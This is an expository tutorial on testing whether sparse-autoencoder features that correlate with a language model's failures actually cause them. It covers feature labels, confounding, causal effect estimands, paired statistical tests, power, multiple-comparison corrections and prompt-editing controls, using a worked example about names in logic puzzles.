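# Testing whether a sparse autoencoder feature that tracks a language model's failures causes them

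## What it means for a feature to track failure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers developed SAEs for language models to find out what the models represent, and some now use them to look for what the models get wrong. They run a model on a set of test questions, record which features are active on each question, and rank the features by how badly the model does when they are active. Each feature comes with a short label, such as "dates" or "legal reasoning", so the ranking looks like a list of reasons the model fails.

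The list only shows correlations. A feature near the top may be part of the process that produces the failures, or it may happen to be active on questions that the model gets wrong for some other reason. Telling these apart takes experiments on the prompts and on the feature itself, which are hard to design or judge without knowing what a feature is and where its label came from.

### From activations to features

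A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's numbers using the surrounding tokens, so partway through the stack the numbers for "bank" depend on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The numbers at a given layer are called that layer's activations. The last layer's activations determine the output, which is a probability for each possible next token or, in a model built for classification, a score for each category.

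Reading these numbers one at a time does not get far, because a single one usually takes part in encoding many unrelated concepts. An SAE re-expresses them in a longer list in which most entries are zero. Write $x$ for the activations of one token at one layer. The encoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ hold numbers learned in training and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The entry $f_j$ is the activation level of feature $j$ on that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

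$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$, a fixed pattern in activation space that the decoder adds in proportion to $f_j$. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more entries of $f$ to zero. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest entries for each token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a small example, in which a news classifier has 768 activations per token and its SAE has 6,144 features, exactly 8 of which can be active at once. SAEs for larger models commonly have between 16,384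 and 262,144 features.

The autoencoder's training loss has no term for meaning or failure. Researchers have found empirically that individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts, but there are exceptions. Sometimes two features split one concept arbitrarily. Sometimes a feature that seems to track a concept is inactive in certain cases because a more specialized feature activates instead. So an inactive feature does not show that the model lacks the corresponding information, and a failure rate for "prompts where the feature is active" may cover only some of the prompts that a reader would expect from the feature's label.

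### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a typical method, in which the labeling model is shown ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and is asked what distinguishes them. A second model can then grade the label by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. People are often barely involved in this process, and there are no known correct labels to check against.

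Feature labels can be badly wrong. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a public label described one feature as covering web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all. The feature was specific to the programming language Dart. Another label read "third-person singular verbs", but the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper chose these cases to demonstrate a better labeling method, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides indirect evidence of their frequency. It examines feature descriptions that were written by a model trained for the task and marked wrong by an automatic judge. It attributes 43.5% of these supposed errors to poor original labels and 27% to the trained model.

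Even a correct label may fail to single out a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had labeled and found only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, spread over 18 layers and two models. If one of these features appeared on a list of failure-related features, its label would not explain why it was there and the other hundred were not. The experts' side notes offer some hints, such as that one of these features is active in algebra contexts and another mainly on objects of prepositions. A short label omits these details, which could well be what matters for failure.

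Label scores catch some of these problems. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a test that checks whether new texts written from the label activate the feature penalizes labels that are too broad, while a test that matches the label against known activating texts penalizes labels that are too narrow. A label can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. For someone about to edit prompts, a label that is too broad is probably worse, since adding the property it describes may not activate the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into five categories: well explained, missed syntax, missed context, noisy activation and incoherent splitting. Rewriting the label can fix the two "missed" categories. Noisy activation, where the activating examples have nothing in common, and incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept arbitrarily, are faults in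 the features, so a new label cannot fix them.

A good score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but McCann cites earlier work in which such scores did not reliably predict the effect of intervening on the feature.

### Turning features into guesses about failure

The simplest ranking, which Kerrigan and colleagues built into their tool, orders features by error rate. A feature's error rate is the share of texts that the model misclassifies, among all texts in which the feature activates on at least one token. When five PhD students tried the tool, some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. They could not tell from the short snippets shown whether the model or the answer key was wrong. Any investigation should check for labeling errors early, because a feature that tracks mislabeled test items will look exactly like one that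 tracks failure.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a more graded version. Their method, Competency Gaps, begins with an activation score for each feature $c$ on each prompt $i$, which is the feature's average activation over the prompt's tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j \mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j},c)$$

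Here $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$th token and $|x_i|$ the number of tokens. Averaging keeps long prompts from dominating, but it also means that a feature with one strong activation in a long prompt gets a low score. (Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over tokens instead, which has the opposite bias.) The method then computes the model's performance on a benchmark $b$, weighting each prompt by this score:

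$$\chi_{\mathrm{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

where $m_b(i)$ is the benchmark's own mark for the model's answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature scores 0.5 on a prompt that the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one that it gets right. The weighted performance is $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17, although the model answered half the prompts correctly. Averaging over all benchmarks on which the feature is active gives its overall score, and low scores mark suspected weaknesses.

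Applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ten benchmarks, the method gave one of the lowest scores to a feature labelled "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". A low score means only that the model earned lower marks on items where the feature was more active. The benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, so the score doesn't show that the model is bad at refusing. Another low-scoring feature had a label about adjusting image contrast, although the model handles only text. When the researchers inspected it, they found that image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials had activated it.

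Bohacek and colleagues are explicit about the main weakness of the score, which they call the "hard-question confound". A feature may score low simply because it is active on the hardest items. This takes very little to produce. Imagine 100 questions, half easy and half hard, with the model answering 90% of the easy ones correctly and 30% of the hard ones. A feature is active, always at the same strength, on 5 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and it makes no difference to the answer in either group. Its score comes out at

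$$\frac{5 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.3}{25} = 0.42$$

against an overall accuracy of 0.60. The feature looks 18 points worse than average while doing nothing. Difficulty here is a confounder, a factor that varies with the feature and also affects failure. The authors leave calibrating for it to future work.

Their robustness checks do not help with this. They reran the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the examples, and the overall scores moved very little (a standard deviation of 0.014). This suggests that sampling noise is small, but a confounded score is just as stable as a sound one. They also scored Llama's answers using features from a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes among the weakest concepts. They take this as a sign that the method is stable. It also suggests that much of the ranking reflects the content of the questions, which both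 models read, and that a low score is weak evidence about anything specific to Llama's internals.

### Hypothesis generation with SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related three-step method from social science, where the thing to explain might be clicks on a headline or a politician's party.

To encode the texts, the researchers first train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts, and use it to compute feature activations for every text in the dataset. Second, they select features by fitting a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features together. A penalty forces most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers tune it until the desired number of features remains. Fitting the features together tends to remove redundant ones, which computing a separate error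 rate for each feature does not do. Third, to label each selected feature, they give a language model texts with high and low activation and have it propose several descriptions. They keep the description that best separates 100 high-activation texts from 100 low-activation ones. Each label they keep serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

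Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a mediocre label can cost. Let $Z$ indicate that the feature is active, $\hat{Z}$ that the text has the property named in the label, and $Y$ the outcome, between 0 and 1. The separation score $S$ is the absolute difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, or with and without the property. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\,\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

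Precision is how often the feature is active when the property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the feature is active. If a feature has a 30-point gap in failure rate, and its label has precision 0.8 and recall 0.9 for a property found in a tenth of prompts, the right-hand side of the bound is $0.2/0.9$, about 0.22. The bound then guarantees a gap of only 8 points for the property. The property's actual gap may be larger, but most of the feature's gap can disappear even when the label seems quite accurate.

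On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses remained statistically significant on texts not used to generate them, compared with at most 24 for competing methods. Checking hypotheses on new texts is a better test of prediction than ranking features and reporting the extremes from the same data, because the few features that look worst out of tens of thousands will usually look less bad on new questions.

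Testing whether a feature tracks failure only tests prediction. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes a case from political text in which language about national parks predicts a speaker's party because public lands are unevenly distributed across states, even though parks are not an inherently partisan topic. The paper addresses this by comparing texts within groups, such as the same policy area or period. It also shows that a relation can reverse direction between groups and so disappear when the groups are pooled. Comparing within groups deals with the confounders that a researcher thinks to name. For model failures, question difficulty is an obvious candidate, if it can be measured independently.

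Movva and colleagues encode the texts with a separate embedding model, which is reasonable when the outcome is human clicks. If someone used the same pipeline to study a language model's failures, the features would come from the embedding model rather than the model under test. They could suggest which inputs lead to failures, but a researcher could not switch them off inside the failing model.

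### What SAEs are good for

In *Position*, the same five researchers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) later argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The negative results they review all start with a concept chosen in advance. Across 113 classification tasks, detectors built on SAE features failed to beat detectors built directly on the model's activations. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAE-based steering at making a model's output include a given concept. The positive results start with an outcome and search for concepts associated with it. One of their two main examples is their own hypothesis-generation work, and they acknowledge more recent successes in using SAEs to act on known concepts, so the distinction is best read as a tendency.

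Once an SAE has suggested a property, anyone can mark which texts have it and check whether it correlates with failure, without using the SAE again. An unreliable feature therefore does limited damage, because the check will expose a bad suggestion. But the check won't expose a false claim about the feature itself. Testing that kind of claim requires the researcher to act on a concept already identified, and SAEs have a weaker record at this than at suggesting concepts.

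### Three claims that a ranked list runs together

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes between claiming that a feature predicts sentiment, that it is useful for steering sentiment, and that it mediates the model's own judgment of sentiment. Each claim needs different evidence. The following claims about failures can be confused in the same way.

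- The prediction claim is that the model fails more often on prompts where the feature is active. The test is to compare failure rates on fresh prompts with and without the feature active.
- The input claim is that the property named in the label causes failures. The test is to edit prompts so that they gain or lose that property, leave the rest alone, and compare failure rates.
- The mediation claim is that the feature inside the model carries the property's effect to the output. The test is to suppress or strengthen the feature while the model runs and see whether the failures that the property produces go away or appear.

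None of these claims guarantees the next. In the example of the hundred questions, the prediction claim holds, though the gap disappears within the easy group and within the hard group, and the other two claims are false. A property can cause failures through some other part of the model while the feature only responds to the same input. A feature can also contribute to failures even if its label is wrong. If the feature that is active on "Hates" in film titles contributed to failures, editing third-person verbs in ordinary sentences would not reveal it, and a researcher might drop a feature that deserved attention.

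Bohacek and colleagues found that a feature labeled "Foreign languages, names" had a low performance score for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. In one small experiment, they wrote a logic problem with two characters and ran it ten times with the characters unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right in 80% of the unnamed runs and 30% of the named ones, which they describe as direct evidence of a foreign-name weakness.

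The experiment is the right kind to test the input claim, but the evidence is weak. The difference between eight out of ten and three out of ten has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, and all twenty runs use a single problem. There was also no version with names such as Peter and John, so the drop could come from having names at all. For the mediation claim, the paper reports neither the feature's activation on the two versions nor any run with the feature suppressed.

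## Stating the claim and deciding how to count failures

The label "Foreign languages, names" doesn't specify which failures to expect. If Qwen3-4B failed with the name Omar but not with Dmitri, or failed on only one kind of puzzle, a supporter of the label could count either result in its favor. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals can guide debugging only if a test could refute them. Such a test requires a component that behaves the same way across contexts, an intervention on it with a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success and failure. Researchers should set the criteria before running the test, because afterwards it is too easy to choose ones that the results already meet.

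### Writing the claim down

One falsifiable version of the claim about names is that, on two-character logic puzzles from a stated collection, Qwen3-4B gets the final answer wrong at least 10 percentage points more often when both characters have Arabic names than when both have common English names. It specifies a property, a set of prompts, a scoring rule and a minimum difference in error rate.

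The comparison with English names separates the effect of Arabic names from the effect of having any names at all. The test also needs to express the property in more than one wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that a property can only reach a model through some particular wording, and the model may be reacting to that wording. A test that uses only Omar and Mahmoud can't distinguish an effect of Arabic names from an effect of those two. Averaging over dozens of names comes closer to measuring the effect of Arabic names in general.

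The same property in a model can look like a minor weakness or a serious one, depending on what else is in the prompts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models tend to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. On word-sharing pairs where the right answer was no, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on pairs from a standard dataset and 56.2% on pairs from a set built to expose the shortcut. The second set also required skills that the standard data rarely call for, such as understanding the passive voice.

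For puzzles with one right answer, the scoring rule can compare responses with an answer key, but it also has to cover refusals and answers that break off early. Open-ended responses usually need another language model as judge, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

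Judges' errors also distort the measured effect. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, a true fall in the failure rate from 50% to 30% looks like a fall from 50% to 34%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds such error rates into the estimate. Errors that are equally common in both conditions only shrink the difference, but a judge that is harsher on answers about Omar can create a difference where none exists. Replacing the names with neutral ones before scoring would prevent this. Where that isn't possible, someone should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand in each condition.

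The claim should specify a change large enough to matter in practice, because a test with enough examples can detect effects that hardly matter. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in professional biographies, Qwen3-32B's preference for "professor" over "nurse" shifted in the expected direction, with a p-value far below any usual threshold. But the swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

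The wording of the claim also has to match the kind of evidence. Shruti Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels. Associational claims concern which things occur together, interventional claims concern what happens on average after a change, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in one particular case. The prediction claim about a feature is associational, and the input and mediation claims are interventional. "The model got this puzzle wrong because of the name" is counterfactual, and an average effect doesn't establish it. The researchers examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the method supports. These are possible overstatements, because the researchers had to decide what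 verbs such as "encodes" assert.

### Which effect to estimate

Let $W=1$ for prompts that have the property and $W=0$ for those that don't. Let $Y(1)$ be a prompt's probability of failure with the property and $Y(0)$ its probability without it, all else equal. These are called potential outcomes because any prompt as written shows only one of them. An edited copy of the prompt gives an estimate of the other.

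Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this notation for reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. The definitions carry over directly to failures. The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all prompts, and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers the prompts that already have the property:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]$$

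$$\mathrm{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid W=1]$$

The corresponding effect among prompts that lack the property, with $W=0$, is the ATU.

The ATT and ATE differ when the property does more harm in some kinds of prompt than in others and isn't equally common in each kind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 puzzles have Arabic names, which add 30 percentage points to the failure rate on long puzzles and nothing on short ones. Sixty of the 100 puzzles with Arabic names are long, but only 200 of all 1,000 puzzles are. The ATT is then 18 percentage points (60% of 30) and the ATE is 6 (20% of 30).

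A failure investigation usually needs the ATT, because the goal is to learn how many of the failures on prompts with the property would go away without it. Removing the property from those prompts estimates the ATT. Adding it to prompts that lack it estimates the ATU, which is under 5 points in this example, so the two experiments can give very different answers and both be correct. The ATU matters more when the property is about to become common, for example because a company is launching its product in Egypt.

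Comparing existing prompts with and without the property, and editing nothing, gives a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid W=0] = \mathrm{ATT} + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid W=0]\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference in failure rate that would exist even if no prompt had the property. Suppose the feature from the earlier example, which is active mostly on hard questions and has no effect, tracks some property exactly. The failure rate is 58% with the property and 34% without it, but the ATT is zero, so all 24 points come from the term in brackets. Real data can be misleading in the same way. Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons gave much larger effects of response length on reward than rewriting the responses did.

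### Necessary and sufficient causes

An average effect leaves open whether the property is behind most of the failures or only a few, and whether it is enough to cause failure by itself. Nitish Joshi and colleagues define two probabilities that separate these, and their definitions adapt easily to failures. Let $Y$ now be 1 if a single response fails and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of necessity is

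$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(0)=0 \mid W=1,\ Y=1\big)$$

which is the chance that a failure on a prompt with the property would have been a success without it. The probability of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(1)=1 \mid W=0,\ Y=0\big)$$

which is the chance that adding the property would turn a success into a failure.

In the original setting, the outcome is the correct answer to a question about a text. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency for one sentence contradicting another, because deleting it often removes the contradiction but inserting it into an arbitrary sentence often doesn't create one. Causes of model failure may well be similar. If Arabic names cause failures only in long puzzles, they could be necessary for many of the observed failures and still be harmless in most prompts.

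Failure rates alone only put limits on the probability of necessity (PN). Suppose prompts with the property fail 50% of the time, and 30% of the time after an edit removes it. At least 20 of every 50 original failures must have gone away, so PN is at least 40%. It could be as high as 100% if the edit fixed every original failure and caused new ones in prompts that used to succeed. Looking at individual prompts helps, but a response that succeeds after the edit might have succeeded on a second try without it.

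Internal interventions raise a related problem. Shruti Joshi and colleagues note that if changing a component changes the behavior, the intervention is one sufficient way to change it. Other components might do the same job, so the result doesn't justify calling this one *the* mechanism.

### Responses are not prompts

Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so the same puzzle can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. Each prompt has its own probability of failure, and a single response is a crude measurement of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the noise splits up when a researcher samples $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each:

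$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated failure rate, $x$ is a prompt's probability of failure, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single responses to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks every term, but adding responses per prompt shrinks only the last one.

If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. Thirty prompts with one response each give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. One prompt with thirty responses gives a standard error of about 30 points, because the responses provide almost no information about other prompts, even though they measure that one well. Someone who treated the thirty responses as thirty prompts would wrongly report 9 points for the single prompt too. The names experiment has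 this problem because it uses a single puzzle.

Variants of a prompt have the same problem in a milder form. Ten paraphrases of one puzzle share most of its difficulty, so they provide much less evidence than ten different puzzles. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. One remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, includes all of each question's variants and responses, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies.

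Miller advises against setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which removes the randomness by making the model always pick its likeliest next token. A model that gives a one-word answer and is wrong 51% of the time would then be wrong every time. In the example above, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. It also tests the model under settings that its users may not have. When the answer is a single token, it is better to read off the model's probability of giving the wrong one, which removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behavior.

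### Comparing the same prompts before and after

The cheapest way to get a more precise result is to run the same prompts with and without the property. Hard puzzles tend to stay hard in both versions, so looking at the change within each puzzle removes much of the variation between puzzles. Suppose a researcher takes 100 puzzles with Arabic names, replaces the names with English ones, and collects one response to each version:

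| | Fails after the edit | Succeeds after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails before the edit** | 22 | 28 |
| **Succeeds before the edit** | 8 | 42 |

The failure rate falls from 50% to 30%. McNemar's test uses only the puzzles whose outcome changed. If the edit made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. With $b$ puzzles going from failure to success and $c$ going the other way,

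$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{28-8}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 3.3$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

The choice of test version matters in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The traditional "exact" version is too conservative. Its false positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, when up to 5% is allowed, so it misses real effects. They recommend the formula above if slightly exceeding 5% is acceptable, and otherwise a "mid-p" version, which makes a simple adjustment to the exact p-value. The evaluation software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 outcomes change and a "continuity-corrected" test otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, and anyone relying on the software's defaults will need more prompts to detect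 the same effect.

A confidence interval is more useful than the p-value, because it can be compared with the size of change in the claim. With $N$ puzzles, the difference is $(b-c)/N$ and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{36-4}}{100} \approx 0.057$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 31 points. This excludes zero, which is good evidence that the edit matters. It doesn't quite establish the claim of at least 10 points. The interval also helps with negative results. A large p-value may only mean that there were too few prompts, whereas an interval that lies entirely within, say, 5 points of zero is evidence that any effect is small. The researcher has to choose that margin in advance too.

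With several responses per version, the researcher can compute each puzzle's change in failure rate and divide the standard deviation of these changes by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error. The extra responses can reduce noise a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a benchmark of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many responses as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, but one model's results on two versions of a prompt should be at least as closely matched if the edit is small.

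### How many prompts to use

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For two separate sets of prompts with one response each, the number needed in each set is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% therefore takes

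$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25+0.21)}{0.04} \approx 90$$

prompts in each arm, or about 180 altogether. Smaller effects are much more expensive. A fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 per arm.

In a paired test, the term in square brackets becomes the share of prompts whose outcome changes, minus the squared difference. If 36% of outcomes change, as in the table, the term is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, and about 63 prompts, each run in both versions, are enough. If 24% change, about 40 are enough. A small pilot can estimate the share of outcomes that change. When prompts are scarce, sampling more responses per prompt partly makes up for it. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

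### Choosing one feature out of thousands

All of this assumes that the researcher picked the feature before seeing the data. A feature picked from the top of a list ranked by failure rate will usually have a lower rate on new prompts, and the drop can be large. Suppose that 10,000 features are each active on 50 prompts, that the model fails 40% of the time, and that none of the features is related to failure. Sampling noise alone gives each feature's failure rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the features vary independently, the worst one will typically have a failure rate of about 67%, which will fall back to about 40% on new prompts. Real features overlap, and some do track failure, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

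The solution is to use one set of prompts to choose the feature and another to estimate its effect. The second set must not inform any other choice either, including the wording of the edit and the strength of any internal intervention. Selecting individual prompts causes a similar problem. If a researcher collects puzzles that the model failed once and then edits them, the model will solve some of them on the next attempt even if the edits do nothing, so the researcher also needs to sample new responses to the unedited versions.

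Even on fresh prompts, testing several features gives several chances of a false positive. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false discovery. With $m$ tests, it compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results it accepts. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

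Suppose five of ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. Holm accepts only the first, because 0.008 is larger than 0.05/9. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first five. Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense for drawing up a shortlist, where a false lead means running one more experiment. Holm is the better choice for a final report that names particular features as causes of failure. For both methods, $m$ has to include every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones.

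Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, takes an intermediate option, testing about 10,000 SAE features at once with a method that limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. Carlson also rewrites the labels of the selected features using the dataset under study and checks them on held-out texts, because ready-made labels usually work poorly on data unlike the SAE's training data.

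### Control conditions

Prompt edits and internal interventions both change more than the property or feature they target, so even an effect measured precisely on fresh prompts may have a different cause than the one claimed. Each of the following controls rules out a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Runs the original prompts twice | Random variation, or a fault in the pipeline, as the source of the difference |
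| Irrelevant edit | Rewords a similar number of tokens and keeps the property | Sensitivity to any change of wording |
| Random feature of matched strength | Suppresses or strengthens another feature, changing the activations by a similar amount | Sensitivity to any disturbance of that size |
| Prompts without the property | Applies the same internal intervention to them | A general effect on failures that has nothing to do with the property |
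| Known effect | Makes a change that should certainly alter the answer | A test too weak to detect anything |

Yang and colleagues found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions altered the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence altered them 14.1% of the time. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when compared with paraphrases of matched length. Matching the length matters because, on two of the three medical questions they tried, answers changed more than twice as often when the paraphrase altered 60% of the tokens as when it altered 5%. The no-change control was not enough by itself. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the model's random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed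 the effect of paraphrasing.

These figures count answers that change in either direction. A paraphrase could change 14% of answers without changing the failure rate, if as many improved as got worse. For a claim about failures, an irrelevant edit matters most when it mostly improves answers or mostly worsens them, for example because the model doing the rewriting also clarifies confusing sentences. Yang and colleagues add that a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, which makes the control too demanding. If changing the property has no larger effect than paraphrasing, that is therefore weak evidence that the property has no effect.

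A single random feature is a weak comparison because it might be unusually harmless or unusually disruptive. If the feature under test is no different from the random ones, its chance of having the largest effect is 1 in 20 when compared with 19 of them and 1 in 100 when compared with 99.

Prompts without the property are informative only if they still activate the feature. If the feature is inactive, setting it to zero changes nothing, and the control succeeds automatically. If suppressing an active feature reduces failures as much on prompts without the property as on prompts with it, the feature probably contributes to failure for some reason other than the property in its label.

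The effect of an edit should be tested directly against the effect of a control edit. Suppose that removing Arabic names lowers the failure rate by a statistically significant 12 points, and that an irrelevant edit lowers it by 8 points, which is not significant. These two results don't show that only the names matter. That also requires a confidence interval for the 4-point difference between the two edits on the same puzzles.

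## Editing prompts to add or remove the property

To test whether Arabic names make a model fail more logic puzzles than English names do, a researcher needs two versions of each puzzle that ideally differ only in the names. Such pairs are hard to produce because changing one thing about a text tends to change others.

### Producing the two versions

For the names claim, the procedure looks like this.

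1. Write the edit instruction. It should give the property, its new value and what has to stay the same. "Replace Omar with Peter and Mahmoud with John throughout, and change nothing else" is better than "make the names English", which might prompt an editor to move the story from Cairo to London.
2. Edit in both directions. Put English names into the puzzles that have Arabic ones, and Arabic names into the puzzles that have English ones. The first set estimates the ATT and the second the ATU, so the results should stay separate.
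3. Check every edited puzzle, or a large random sample, before looking at any responses. The checker confirms that all the names changed and then solves the puzzle again. If the question is who has the keys, the right answer changes from Omar to Peter. If it is whose name comes first in the alphabet, the solution itself may change, and the researcher has to recompute the answer or drop the puzzle.
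4. Run both versions with the same settings, the same number of responses and the same scoring rule. The original needs new responses too.
5. Compare the failure rates puzzle by puzzle, and set the result against the change that an irrelevant edit of similar length produces.

The instruction for the rewriting model usually takes several attempts to get right. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite texts for their study of reward models, it often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. Most prompts are questions or requests, so the instruction should tell the model not to answer them. They also found texts for which the property made no sense. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes had become one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". It is better to exclude such prompts before seeing the results.

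An edit can delete a property or replace it with another value, and the two can give different results. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025) studied whether models' explanations of their answers mention what actually influenced them. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as people's wealth, and then edited one concept at a time. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. In one question, two men help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. When the men's wealth was deleted, both models frequently chose the man asking for help. When the wealth was swapped, so that the man asking for help was rich, both models chose him more often than in the original, GPT-3.5 more than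 twice as often.

Deleting the wealth showed that mentioning it makes these models decline to choose. Swapping it showed that they also treat rich and poor differently.

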